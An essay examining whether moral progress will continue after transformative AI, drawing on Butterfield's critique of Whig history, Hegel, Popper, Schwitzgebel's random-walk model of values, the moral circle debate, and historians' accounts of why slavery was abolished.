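# Whig history and the assumption that moral progress will continue after advanced AI

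## What is Whig history, and what did Butterfield object to?

Most people today condemn slavery, religious persecution and the exclusion of women from the vote, but few did four centuries ago. People often infer from this change that human values have long been improving, and will therefore keep improving after advanced AI has transformed the world. Some critics compare this inference to Whig history, which presents the past as a story of progress that leads to and vindicates the present. The English historian Herbert Butterfield did the most to make the term a criticism, in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931).

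The inference assumes that moral progress, a change for the better in moral beliefs or practices, exists. It also assumes that the improvement would persist through transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This matters a good deal for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, because if values improve by default, longtermists can worry less about whose values shape the centuries after such a change.

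### The Whigs and their historians

The Whigs were the party in English, and later British, politics that favoured the power of Parliament, while their rivals, the Tories, favoured that of the king. In the nineteenth century, several historians, many of them Whigs by party or at least by temperament, told English history as the growth of Parliament and personal liberty through a long fight with kings, popes and Tories. Thomas Babington Macaulay, the most popular of them, opened his *History of England* by describing the previous 160 years as "the history of physical, of moral, and of intellectual improvement".

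The historian of science Nick Jardine (2003) points out in *Whigs and Stories* that "Whig history" already referred to this English constitutional genre before 1931. By then, other historians had been complaining about its anachronisms for some forty years. Butterfield extended the word "Whig" to any historian who sides with Protestants and Whigs, praises revolutions provided they succeeded, and tells a story that amounts to "the ratification if not the glorification of the present".

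Butterfield's main target was Lord Acton (1834–1902), a Cambridge professor and a Catholic, whom he considered the most self-aware of the Whig historians. Acton wanted historians to act as judges, holding the powerful to a moral standard and leaning towards severity in doubtful cases. He is an awkward example of belief in moral progress, though, since Butterfield himself quotes him as seeing little "progress in ethics" between St John and the Victorians. Butterfield considered him a Whig because he habitually judged the dead according to his liberal sympathies.

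Butterfield names very few of the historians he is attacking, and Macaulay does not appear at all. Readers have long complained about his choice of targets. William Cronon, writing as president of the American Historical Association (2012), recalled E. H. Carr's joke that the only Whig the book named was the politician Charles James Fox, who was not a historian, and the only historian was Acton, who was not a Whig. The joke is not quite fair, because Butterfield's first chapter discusses Henry Hallam, who was both, and Acton sat in the House of Commons as a Whig.

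### The argument of the book

Butterfield starts with how historians choose what to study. He grants that studying the past with some reference to the present may in a sense be inescapable, but he objects when that reference is "direct and perpetual". A historian who studies the sixteenth century with the twentieth constantly in mind will treat as important the people who resemble us and those who got in their way, and will then divide them into friends and enemies of progress. Histories written this way set Luther against the popes, Parliament against Charles I, and Fox against the younger Pitt, and the modern reader knows at once which side to favor in each pair.

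The Whig historian then links the friends of progress in a line from Martin Luther, who began the Protestant revolt against the papacy in 1517, through a long succession of Whigs to modern liberty. The line may be a harmless way to arrange material, but Butterfield objects that the historian forgets having drawn it and comes to assume that people who resemble each other must be causally connected.

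Butterfield had several arguments against the claim that Luther and the Reformation caused modern liberty. Luther did not want what he supposedly brought about. He rebelled against the secularisation of church and society, and he shrank from some of his own principles of freedom when he saw their consequences. The Calvinists, another set of Protestant heroes, faced no rivals in Geneva and New England, and the result there does not look much like liberty. The Puritans did serve liberty in England, which Butterfield explains by their having been for so long a minority and against the government. Even if some modern freedom would not exist without Luther, that does not make him its author, any more than Columbus is the author of modern America. Butterfield compares calculating how much of liberty is due to Luther with working out how much of the price of a suit bought in 1930 is due to the weaving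 firm, how much to the inventor of the spinning jenny and how much to the inventor of the steam engine.

The Calvinist case is the strongest of these because it comes closest to a comparison. The doctrine stays roughly the same while the power of its adherents differs, though a great deal else differs too.

Butterfield's underlying objection was that Whig history is circular. Whig historians select their material on the assumption of progress, forget having done so, and then present progress as a finding of their research. Butterfield did not object to historians believing in progress. He wrote that assumptions do no harm as long as we are conscious that they are assumptions.

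Butterfield claimed that history grows "more whig in proportion as it becomes more abridged". A historian with ten volumes to fill can include the failed schemes, the accidents and the losing side's reasons, but one with a single chapter must leave out nearly everything, and the easiest way to choose is to keep whatever matters from our point of view. This removes the material that would have shown how indirect the route to the present was, so the short version tells a different story from the long one. Specialists keep correcting individual episodes, but general historians accept the corrections as exceptions and leave the outline unchanged.

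Butterfield did not think a Tory or Catholic history, biased the other way, could restore the balance. A Tory historian has to slant the account deliberately, whereas the Whig bias comes from abridging history and affects even people with no Whig loyalties. Hallam, for example, bitterly opposed the Great Reform Bill, which widened the vote in 1832, yet wrote without sympathy for earlier men who had resisted change as he did.

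Magna Carta illustrates the procedure. King John granted the charter in 1215 to rebellious barons, and much of it concerns what a king could demand from the men who held land of him. A reader looking for the origins of the modern constitution will find clauses about lawful judgment and consent to taxes, read them in isolation, and take them for a statement of the rights of the people. Read as a whole, the charter is what Butterfield calls a feudal document in a feudal setting, with implications other than those we had taken for granted. Seventeenth-century controversialists read it as a statement of popular rights. They found in it the ideas they had brought to it, so they could learn nothing from it about their own time. Butterfield says they were arguing in a circle, and adds "perhaps happily for them", presumably because the mistake was good for English liberty.

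Butterfield instead traces the present to many interacting causes and to conflict between parties, rather than along a single line to one party's victory. Sixteenth-century Protestants and Catholics agreed that there was one true religion and that church and society should rest on it exclusively. Neither side sought toleration, but neither could get rid of the other, so their successors had to work out how to make life bearable in a society with two religions, a problem nobody had wanted. Religious liberty came out of that problem by routes almost too intricate to trace. Butterfield describes the modern world as a result "which often neither party wanted or even dreamed of", though it took the clash of both to produce it. He likewise explains the British constitution as a set of compromises that Whigs and Tories forced on each other.

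Luther's actual influence fits the pattern too. He was sure that a Christian prince would serve religion, so he called on princes to reform the church, which helped them become its masters. A historian who takes such cases seriously will ask how our religious liberty arose rather than to whom we owe it, and will first find out why people in the sixteenth century were so inclined to persecute.

### Did Butterfield believe in progress?

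All this suggests that Butterfield had no faith in progress, and most scholars have read him that way. On the standard reading, which his biographers Michael Bentley and C. T. McIntire share, he used historical detail to undermine teleology, the view that history moves towards an end or in a set direction. On this reading, one finds less direction in history the more closely one studies it.

Butterfield's next book on the subject, *The Englishman and His History* (1944), seems to contradict his earlier objection. Published during the Second World War, it celebrated the Whig interpretation for its wonderful effect on English politics. J. G. A. Pocock, a former student of his, called the apparent contradiction "das Herbert Butterfieldproblem", after an old German puzzle about how to reconcile Adam Smith's two great books. Keith Sewell argued that Butterfield was defending the Whig story as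 useful, without withdrawing his objection to it as history. Bentley and others accept this explanation.

Jack Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling ‘das Herbert Butterfieldproblem’*, argues that there was no contradiction. On his reading, Butterfield rejected only partisan progress, the kind that one party can claim as its own work and turn into a general principle for present politics. Butterfield still believed in a progress that no party owns, because it emerges from the interaction of opposed parties and nobody can specify it in advance. Much of the evidence is in Butterfield's vocabulary. He treats liberty as an achievement, discusses where our gratitude for it should go, and protests that Whig historians deny Catholics and Tories their share in the making of the present. Sharing out credit in this way makes sense only if the present is an improvement on the past. In his last chapter he calls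 constitutional government and religious liberty "the cooperative achievement of all humanity", a phrase in which the conservative writer Paul Gottfried detected something like Hegel's World Spirit.

If Haughton is right, the two books are fairly consistent. The Whig politicians Butterfield praised in 1944 worked by compromise and treated the past as a common inheritance, while the Whig historians he attacked in 1931 had divided it between heroes and obstacles. Both books also discuss the seventeenth-century misreading of the Middle Ages. Butterfield's earlier remark was "perhaps happily for them", and in 1944 he expanded on it by congratulating the English on having had ancestors who did not see the Middle Ages "as they really were". Jardine had also found little real inconsistency. In his view, Butterfield changed his mind about the uses of Whig history but not about its methods.

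Haughton argues persuasively that Butterfield thought liberty was good and its arrival an achievement. He is less persuasive when he argues that Butterfield thought the details of the past themselves point towards progress. Butterfield wrote that we may believe in progress or in providence and read it into history if we like. He thought historians could add a sense of how crooked the route is, and how progress goes astray and comes back, "if it does return", by a back door. It sounds as if Butterfield already had his faith when he studied the past and did not claim to have derived it from the evidence.

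An optimist about future values can take only limited comfort from this more hopeful Butterfield, for two further reasons. According to Jardine, he never questioned that there had been scientific, technological or constitutional progress, but he often questioned whether mankind had progressed morally. And the progress that Haughton attributes to him depends on opposed parties and can fail if a single group comes to dominate.

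### Two cheers, and no forecast

In his American Historical Association column, Cronon used Butterfield's point about abridgement against him. Nobody can write history without abridging it. If abridgement makes history Whig, then all history is somewhat Whig, and the word loses much of its force as an accusation. Historians also owe the public an account of how the present came about. Things did change, and a story isn't false just because it ends somewhere different from where it began. Butterfield's own *The Origins of Modern Science* tells a story of this kind.

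Cronon gave the Whig interpretation qualified support. He thought historians should understand people in the past on their own terms, keep the accidents and turning points in the story, and avoid judging by standards they would think unfair if later generations applied similar ones to them. This is a reasonable defence of telling stories about improvement, but stories that keep those accidents and turning points don't support the idea that the improvement was inevitable.

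In his preface, Butterfield presents the book as a study in "the psychology of historians" and leaves the philosophy of history aside. He makes no forecast. If Butterfield was right, anyone who learned about the moral past from short books, including short accounts of how slavery ended, should expect that moral change was less direct and less inevitable than those books make it look, and should put less trust in the apparent trend. But the trend may be real even if historians have exaggerated it. Discounting some of the evidence that values will keep improving weakens the case for improvement without providing evidence that they will stagnate or get worse. Someone who had studied the improvements in full detail, and had good reason to think their causes would persist, could extrapolate from them without committing the fallacy Butterfield described.

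Butterfield came closest to a claim about the future when he remarked that perhaps the greatest lesson of history is how unpredictable the ultimate consequences of any act or decision are. That counts against confident pessimism as much as against confident optimism. To get from his book to a doubt about values after transformative AI, a critic needs a further argument, such as that past improvements depended on events that could easily have gone otherwise, or that the conditions that produced them will no longer hold.

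## Does history have a moral direction?

Butterfield left aside the question of whether history really is heading somewhere. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) had argued that it is. In his *Philosophy of History*, he described world history as "the progress in the consciousness of freedom" and held that philosophers have to recognise this progress as necessary.

Hegel divided history according to how many people a civilisation knew to be free. In his account, the "Oriental" world knew only that one person, the ruler, is free. The Greeks and Romans knew that some are free, which was compatible with slavery. The Germanic nations learned from Christianity that all are free. He thought people in the ancient East lacked freedom because they did not know that human beings as such are free. Even the ruler's freedom, in his view, was mere caprice.

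In Hegel's account, history can reach freedom without anyone aiming at it. People act on their desires and passions, and their actions serve an end they did not have in mind. Hegel's example was Julius Caesar, who fought to protect his own position and so ended the Roman republic, which Hegel thought had to end anyway. Butterfield thought such unintended results showed how unpredictable history is, whereas Hegel thought reason directed them.

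An obvious weakness of Hegel's scheme is that it starts with other people's civilisations and ends with his own. Daniel Wilkinson (2025), in *On Progress*, lists Eurocentrism among five reasons why political theorists gave up on progress. If theorists derive the goal of world history from European history, Europeans can claim that ruling other peoples helps them progress. Hegel's method also seems slightly circular. He wrote that the world looks rational to anyone who looks at it rationally, and that the relation is mutual. He meant this as advice to historians, but Butterfield's readers may take it as an admission that he found reason in history because he assumed it was there.

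Hegel was probably not claiming that history had finished, since he ended by saying that this is the point consciousness has reached, as Herbert Marcuse (1941) points out in *Reason and Revolution*.

### Parker's arc

The popular version of the claim is the line Martin Luther King made famous, "the arc of the moral universe is long, but it bends toward justice". It goes back to a sermon on justice and the conscience that Theodore Parker, a Unitarian minister and abolitionist in Boston, published in 1853. According to Theodore Parker Church's *About That Arc* (2019), the line condenses four sentences from the middle of a long, dense sermon.

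Parker's own wording, which Hanno Sauer quotes in *Moral Teleology* (2023), is more cautious. Parker wrote that he did not pretend to understand the moral universe. The arc was long and "my eye reaches but little ways", so he could not calculate the curve from what he saw and had to divine it by conscience. He then said he was sure, from what he did see, that it bends towards justice. The short version leaves out his admission that he could not see most of the arc.

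Parker seems to have been both making a prediction and urging people to act. In another sermon in the same volume, he assured his congregation that justice was certain to conquer because God's nature guaranteed it, and soon afterwards told them they had work to do.

King combined the two in the same way. In *Remaining Awake Through a Great Revolution*, a sermon he gave at the National Cathedral in Washington four days before his murder, King (1968) said "we shall overcome because" the arc bends toward justice, and the word "because" makes that a prediction. Earlier in the sermon he attacked what he called the myth of time, the idea that racial injustice will disappear if its victims wait patiently. He said that time is neutral and that progress "never rolls in on the wheels of inevitability". He thought people of ill will had so far used time much more effectively than people of goodwill.

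King's remark in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail that time is neutral is compatible with his image of the arc of the moral universe if God's purpose works through human effort. The political theorist Jacob Levy, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, treats the remark as a later and different approach, but King was still using both in 1968. King's confidence rested on God's will and on what he took to be America's goal. Neither he nor Parker was extrapolating from past improvements, so a secular optimist who quotes them adopts their conclusion without the premises that supported it.

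### Trends and laws

A secular optimist can appeal directly to the historical record. The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the standard objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend is only something that continued for a while in a particular place. Popper's example was population growth, which may continue for centuries or even millennia and then change within a decade. He accepted that trends exist and can be explained, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. He accused believers in historical destiny of forgetting those conditions and treating the trend as a law.

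Forced labour shows the danger of extrapolating from past moral progress. As The Volokh Conspiracy notes, most of the world abolished slavery and serfdom in the nineteenth century, and anyone extrapolating in 1900 would have expected the remnants to disappear. Communist and fascist regimes then used slave labour on an enormous scale. Levy argues that such evils came from new ideologies combined with new technical and organisational powers, and were not left over from the past. A longer trend may have survived, but the forecast for the next fifty years would have been badly wrong.

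Despite Popper's objection, an optimist can still argue that moral progress will continue by explaining what conditions produced past improvement and why they should persist. This argument first requires establishing that there was an improvement.

### Would a random walk look any different?

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel begins with the evidence for moral improvement. People once celebrated aggressive war, even naming their children after Alexander the Great, and now they mostly condemn it. Attitudes to slavery, genocide and the rights of women have changed similarly. The problem with this evidence is that anyone who accepts the moral views of their own time will judge them closer to the truth than earlier ones. A Spartan warrior or a Virginian planter would have thought our values badly mistaken.

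Schwitzgebel makes the worry precise by imagining that a culture's values vary along 26 dimensions, A to Z, each running from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, while another, which believes that people ought to favour their own race, puts it at −0.3. On the random walk theory, the values shift by chance and never improve, whereas on the arc theory they tend over long periods towards whatever values are objectively best.

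A simple example, with invented numbers and ignoring the limits of −1 and +1, shows how deceptive a random walk can be. Suppose that each of the 26 values drifts independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per century. Random steps partly cancel out, so over n centuries a single value typically moves about 0.1 × √n. Combining all 26 using Pythagoras' theorem gives a typical distance from today's values of 0.1 × √(26n).

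| Time | Typical distance from today's values |
|---|---|
| 10 centuries ago | 1.61 |
| 5 centuries ago | 1.14 |
| 1 century ago | 0.51 |
| Now | 0 |
| 1 century ahead | 0.51 |
| 5 centuries ahead | 1.14 |

Looking back, we would see values move steadily toward our own for a thousand years, although nothing in the process favours ours. We would even think that progress had sped up, since the distance to our values falls by 0.47 in the first five centuries and by 1.14 in the last five. Someone who lived five centuries ago would have seen the same movement toward their own values, and would regard everything since as decline. Our descendants will drift away from our values as we drifted away from our ancestors' values, and they will presumably see that as progress.

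We would see the past approach our values whether or not there had been any moral progress. That observation alone is therefore not evidence that history has a moral direction, though moral progress may still be real.

Schwitzgebel proposes a test that could distinguish the theories. Researchers would survey the moral values of many cultures over several centuries or, better, millennia. They would check whether cultures tend to move towards certain values and stay near them, and whether different cultures change in the same direction. If the right figure for some value is +0.8, cultures already near it should stay there or soon return, while a culture at −0.6 should climb towards it with some relapses. On the random walk theory, no value is hard to leave, and about as many cultures should tighten their rules about sexual purity as relax them.

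He admits that this would be difficult to do well. An anonymous commenter on the post added that a random walk can have momentum. If a change in one direction makes further change in that direction more likely, a culture may move steadily for centuries after a first change that happened by chance, and its history will look just like an arc. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said this was why comparing cultures would be more informative than following one. But cultures copy and conquer each other, so twenty societies that change in the same direction may amount to a single observation.

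Even a clear result might not establish a *moral* direction. Schwitzgebel credits the philosopher François Kammerer with suggesting that capitalism might be taking over the world's values, which would give history a direction, but not necessarily a good one. Wilkinson also recounts Isaiah Berlin's argument that liberty and equality can conflict and that there is no common unit for trading them off. If so, a society that gained liberty but lost equality may be neither better nor worse overall.

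### Who left the moral circle?

Optimists often point to the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society treats as morally important. The historian W. E. H. Lecky described in 1869 how concern spreads from the family to the class, the nation, all humanity and finally animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer based his book *The Expanding Circle* on the idea. Such a long trend in a single quantity seems less likely to be an accident.

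Gwern Branwen, in *The Narrowing Circle*, objects that this history includes the beings who entered the moral circle and omits those who left it. The gods were once central to it. In Herodotus, a messenger meets the god Pan on the road, hears him complain that the city neglects him, and reports this to the authorities, who put the matter right. The dead have also lost standing. People used to make offerings to their ancestors and endow prayers to be said for centuries, whereas we forget the names of our great-grandparents and let courts set aside old bequests. Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies for paint. Branwen complains that we call every widening of the circle progress and explain away every narrowing by saying that the excluded beings don't exist.

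The natural reply is that only beings who can be harmed count morally, so nobody wrongs Pan by neglecting him if he doesn't exist. Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis making a similar argument about witches. Lewis argued that we stopped executing witches because we stopped believing in them, which is an advance in knowledge, not in morals. He compared this to a man who puts away his mousetraps because he thinks the mice have gone, which doesn't make him humane.

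This reply deals with the gods fairly well, but it also implies that some of the widening of moral concern was an advance in knowledge rather than in morality. This would be true of animals, for example, if people came to treat them better only because they learned that animals feel pain. The dead are a harder case because philosophers disagree about whether breaking a promise to a dead person harms them. The reply doesn't help with prisoners, another of Branwen's examples, because they are alive and can be harmed. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and Branwen doubts that our prisons are much of an improvement on the measured floggings of the past.

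Sauer, who defends moral progress, accepts that the moral circle contracts and thinks this is often good. For example, hereditary nobles have lost their special status in many countries, and courts no longer put pigs on trial. He thinks the circle's size is the wrong measure of progress because some expansions are mistakes, and many people doubt that corporations should count as persons. This seems right, but it means that optimists need reasons other than the circle's growth for calling a change an improvement.

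### Progress without guarantees

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, faced the circularity objection after he urged readers to make ethical choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Critics asked why they should care what future people think, given that values merely change. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that he meant changes that you yourself would consider improvements, perhaps because they result from better knowledge or reasoning, rather than whatever changes happen to come next.

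Believing that history has a moral direction doesn't require moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Karnofsky calls himself a "moral quasi-realist" and compares ethics to taste in art, which he thinks people can cultivate even though it is subjective. He expects most readers to agree that the growing acceptance of homosexuality was more than a random change, and has little to offer those who don't.

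Karnofsky's distinction lets us call a change progress because of the reasons behind it, without assuming that later is better. But it also makes forecasting harder, because anyone who predicts moral progress has to explain why the passage of time should bring it.

Sauer defends a much weaker teleology than Hegel's. He claims only that some mechanisms push societies towards moral improvement more often than not. His view doesn't involve a final state, a guiding spirit or fixed laws of history, and it doesn't guarantee progress.

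The main mechanism behind moral progress is cultural evolution. Each generation copies its moral code from the last and makes mistakes, some of them random. But people also select norms by imitating, joining and staying in societies that treat them better, so norms that serve more people's interests tend to spread, while norms that benefit nobody tend to die out. Population growth strengthens this tendency, because a large society has to find terms on which strangers will cooperate. Laws and institutions then preserve these gains, so progress doesn't depend on each generation being born kinder than the last.

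Sauer's best example is the law of Magdeburg, a German trading town that received privileges from the emperor in the late tenth century. Under its law a man no longer had to answer for a murder his son committed. This was fairer and deterred crime better, since a murderer could no longer shift the punishment on to relatives. Other towns were copying Magdeburg by 1038, and more than eighty eventually adopted its laws and institutions.

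Sauer argues that social change is not mere drift, because values have moved together. Societies that turn against discrimination, for example, don't usually take up aggressive war at the same time. This is evidence against the simplest random walk, in which the 26 values move independently. It is weaker evidence for a moral direction, because growing wealth or the influence of a few powerful countries could also move many values at once.

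Practices can also spread without being good. What spread in Magdeburg was good, but when societies compete by force, bad practices can spread too, since a state that conscripts its young men may defeat one that doesn't. The Volokh Conspiracy counts mass conscription, which even liberal democracies adopted in the twentieth century, as a moral step backwards. Sauer's argument requires cases like Magdeburg to outweigh cases like conscription, and that depends on how free people are to leave, copy and protest.

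Sauer gives two answers to the charge of circularity. First, we also judge past science by present standards, and nobody concludes that science hasn't advanced. Second, our values replaced older ones gradually. People who lived under the old rules found fault with them, tried new ones a few at a time, and kept those that worked, and then their neighbours copied them. The second answer is good where it is true, but it relies on a story about how the change happened, and Butterfield's warning about abridgement applies to exactly this sort of story.

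Sauer also has to explain why so little moral progress happened for most of human history. He suggests that progress comes in S-shaped bursts, slow at first, then rapid, then levelling off, after which a society may or may not have another. He accepts that societies can get stuck on a bad path. So even if he is right about the past few centuries, we can't tell from his theory whether we are near the beginning or the end of a burst.

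### Values that improved and values that drifted

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested that some values may follow an arc and others a random walk. In the clearest cases of improvement, people who had been treated badly came to be treated better. Armstrong thinks that almost anyone in history would have agreed that a slave would be better off free if freeing him did not harm society. Past defenders of slavery mostly denied that slaves would be better off free, or said that freeing them would do too much harm to others.

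Other values have changed without moving in a consistent direction. Our ancestors might be horrified that we rarely see our second cousins, or that we meekly let the courts defend our honour. People at different times have also disagreed about the right balance between pride and humility, or between honesty and tact, and there is little sign that they are converging.

This division gives a mixed forecast. We can expect people to find more ways of benefiting each other as knowledge and resources grow, so the improvements should continue. The drifting values will keep drifting, which will look like degeneration to us, although a neutral observer might call it mere difference. Schwitzgebel's test would then need to treat each value separately, since an average over all 26 could hide a real trend in a few of them.

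The line between the two groups depends on a moral judgment. When slavery ended, slaveholders lost income, and some also lost a way of life they valued. To count abolition as a plain gain, we have to give the slave's interests the same weight as the master's, which is what slaves and masters disagreed about. Most of us are happy to do that, but then we are measuring improvement by the standard of equal concern. Anyone who forecasts that the improvement will continue is assuming that people with power will keep accepting that standard, or that others will be able to force them to.

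## Was the abolition of slavery bound to happen?

The abolition of slavery is the standard example of moral progress. Almost everybody now considers it an improvement, including people who agree on little else in ethics. If abolition was bound to happen, optimists about future moral progress would have a much stronger case, because whatever made it inevitable might still be operating.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that it depended on events or choices that could have gone differently. He wants to show that choices made now could shape values for a very long time, especially if AI leads to value lock-in, in which one set of values prevails and becomes hard to change. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him as saying, a little more cautiously, that abolition was "at least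 arguably" significantly contingent.

### Virtue or profit?

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. For decades its navy also hunted other countries' slave ships. In 1869 Lecky placed England's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that British scholars and the British public continued to treat abolition as proof of national virtue, and of the benefits of empire, until well into the twentieth century. This story fits the pattern Butterfield described, with the abolitionists as friends of progress and the planters as its enemies.

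The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known reply in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), where he argued that Britain abandoned its slave system because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and because a free-market ideology spread after American independence. Nineteenth-century French and Spanish writers had already suspected that British humanitarianism was a cover for British interests.

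From the 1970s, economic historians rejected the claim about profits, most influentially Seymour Drescher in *Econocide* (1977), because they found that the Atlantic slave economy stayed profitable well into the nineteenth century. According to Wyman-McCarthy, the claim about ideology lasted better and led historians to look for causes in society at large as well as in campaigners' consciences. Historians still argue about another of Williams's claims, that profits from slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution.

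*What We Owe the Past*, published in the journal Logos, accuses MacAskill of dismissing Williams to deny any link between capitalism and slavery. It points out that he cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. This criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because Blackburn's remark seems to be about slavery's contribution to industry. Slave profits could have helped British industry grow even if falling profits did not cause abolition.

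### People who disapproved and did nothing

MacAskill relies most on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, who asked in *Moral Capital* (2006) why a movement against the slave trade began in Britain in the late 1780s and not earlier. A new realization that slavery was wrong does not easily explain the timing. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown says that just about every moral and religious system had already described slavery as in some way against nature. Roman and medieval lawyers agreed but accepted it as a custom of nations. Before the eighteenth century, people challenged particular practices, such as the Spanish enslavement of Native Americans, but there was no movement to abolish slavery everywhere.

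Even being enslaved did not always turn people against slavery. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Brown described West African princes who traded in slaves until slavers seized them and shipped them to the Americas. They eventually got home and went straight back to trading slaves.

Brown thinks earlier historians underestimated the gap between holding a view and acting on it. They tended to assume that having the right values was enough to explain why people acted on them. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he does a lot and considers ethically indefensible. He expects people in the future to suppose, wrongly, that we hadn't noticed the problem. According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah stresses that people made moral arguments against duelling, footbinding and slavery for a long time without changing what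 anyone did. So even if we predict that people will come to disapprove of a practice, we need a further reason to expect them to stop it.

The Quakers, a Protestant group with no priests and no fixed creed, were the first community to act consistently against slavery. Many owned slaves, but nobody had the authority to silence the dissenters among them, who objected that slavery required violence and produced a kind of wealth that Quakers were supposed to distrust. In Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small part of the population, the dissenters won, and by the 1770s a slaveholder could no longer remain a Quaker. In Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slavery, other Quakers quickly suppressed the dissenters. The religion was much the same in both places, which suggests that the dissenters won where giving up slavery would do less economic harm.

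The American Revolution then made slavery useful in political argument. When the colonists appealed to their natural rights against Parliament, Quakers such as the Philadelphia schoolteacher Anthony Benezet asked about the natural rights of slaves. British polemicists called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side proposed to free anyone. But by blaming each other, they came to treat slavery as somebody's fault rather than a fact of life, and opposing it became a mark of virtue, the "moral capital" of Brown's title.

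After Britain lost the American War of Independence, some of its elite began to wonder what was wrong with the empire, and in 1787 a small group founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson its essential member, because he was the first to imagine a national public campaign and devoted himself to it until 1807. Nearly all the campaigners had other aims too. Evangelicals hoped to make piety fashionable, for example, and Clarkson hoped to make his name. Ordinary people signed petitions in huge numbers, partly because signing required no sacrifice.

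Parliament agreed to abolition for reasons that had little to do with slavery. William Pitt's death in 1806 brought in a short-lived ministry that included his old rival Fox, and abolishing the slave trade was one of the few things its members achieved together. The Reform Act of 1832 produced a Parliament much more willing to free slaves, though that was not its purpose. Butterfield thought short histories left out indirect causes like these.

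After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain used diplomacy and its navy to push other countries to give up the slave trade. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an exception, since enslaved people there won their freedom in a revolution that British troops had tried to put down. His claim is more plausible for most other countries, and if it is right, anyone making Schwitzgebel's comparison of cultures should count abolition as roughly one case, not a separate case for each country. MacAskill asks whether abolition is like electricity, which people were more or less certain to adopt once they had the idea, or like the necktie, which men wear all over the world because of a cultural accident.

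### Was slavery ceasing to pay?

MacAskill gives several figures against the still-common assumption that industry would have made slavery pointless. In the years before abolition, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Abolition raised the price of sugar in British shops by about half, and the government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending. Between 1821 and 1830, after Britain had left the trade, slavers took more Africans across the Atlantic than in any other decade except the 1780s. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable, although profits had fallen in some colonies, such as Barbados.

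This is good evidence about 1833 but not about the present, when machines can do much of the heavy work. Brown and MacAskill reply that slaves never did only heavy work, but were also servants, soldiers, craftsmen and Roman officials. Brown thinks the typical slave in history was a girl or a child rather than a strong man.

Owners also valued slavery for the power it gave them. *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets* (Garrett 2025) describes how Adam Smith used psychology and morals as well as economics to explain why slavery persisted. Smith thought slaves cost more in the end than free labourers, yet he told his students in the 1760s that the love of dominating others would probably make slavery perpetual. If he was right about the motive, a fall in profits might have shrunk slavery without ending it.

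### Do wealth and education turn people against slavery?

A different argument for inevitability draws on the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, summarised it as finding that when countries get richer and better educated, people tend to care less about survival and more about self-expression, and to replace traditional religious values with secular ones. Industrialisation might then have turned people against slavery whatever the Quakers did. When Wiblin asked whether Brown gave this any weight, Brown answered "Not at all".

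Brown's counterexamples are the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe, which were deeply committed to slavery, and Rome, which was rich and probably the largest slaveholding society the world had seen. These cases refute the claim that wealth always makes people more humane, but the survey describes a tendency in modern societies with mass education, and Rome was not one of them. A bigger problem for the argument is that the survey began in 1981, when slavery was already illegal almost everywhere, so it can only show how values change in a world that abolition had already shaped.

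Brown raises a similar problem when Wiblin suggests that richer societies care more about harm and fairness. Brown thinks the campaign against slavery helped cause that concern. Opposition to whipping on plantations contributed to opposition to it in the Royal Navy, and campaigners for women's rights learned from the abolitionists. If many later reforms grew partly out of abolition, a long list of reforms is weaker evidence of a general trend than it appears.

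Brown does allow that an economic argument could start from the middle class. Growth enlarged the group of people rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and many of them resented the slaveholders' privileges. He finds this argument too crude and doesn't really believe it, though the effect of the Reform Act fits it fairly well.

### Did its own injustice bring slavery down?

In *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997), the philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that the injustice of slavery helps explain why it ended. Michael Blake (2012) sets out the reasoning in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*. Slavery was unjust because it opposed the "material well-being, autonomy, and dignity" of slaves. The same facts made slavery hard to maintain, because they led slaves to resist, which burdened their masters, and led other people to object on moral grounds.

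The history gives Cohen some support. MacAskill notes that a rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. But slavery had conflicted with slaves' interests for thousands of years. Masters suppressed resistance with terror, and no slave revolt had lasting success before the one in Haiti. Because the conflict was always there, it cannot by itself explain why slavery ended when it did, or let us predict how long another unjust institution will last.

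Blake doubts that the argument applies widely, because people easily persuade themselves that an unjust institution is just. For instance, he thinks economic inequality in the United States is unjust and that many poorer Americans vote to preserve it. He also asks what it takes for an institution to disappear. Americans abolished chattel slavery after the Civil War, but much of what made it repugnant came back under Jim Crow, the regime of racial segregation in the South. MacAskill gives the example of Parchman Farm, a profitable Mississippi prison whose convicts picked cotton under threat of the whip. The prison gave up its worst practices only in the 1970s.

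### How unlikely was it?

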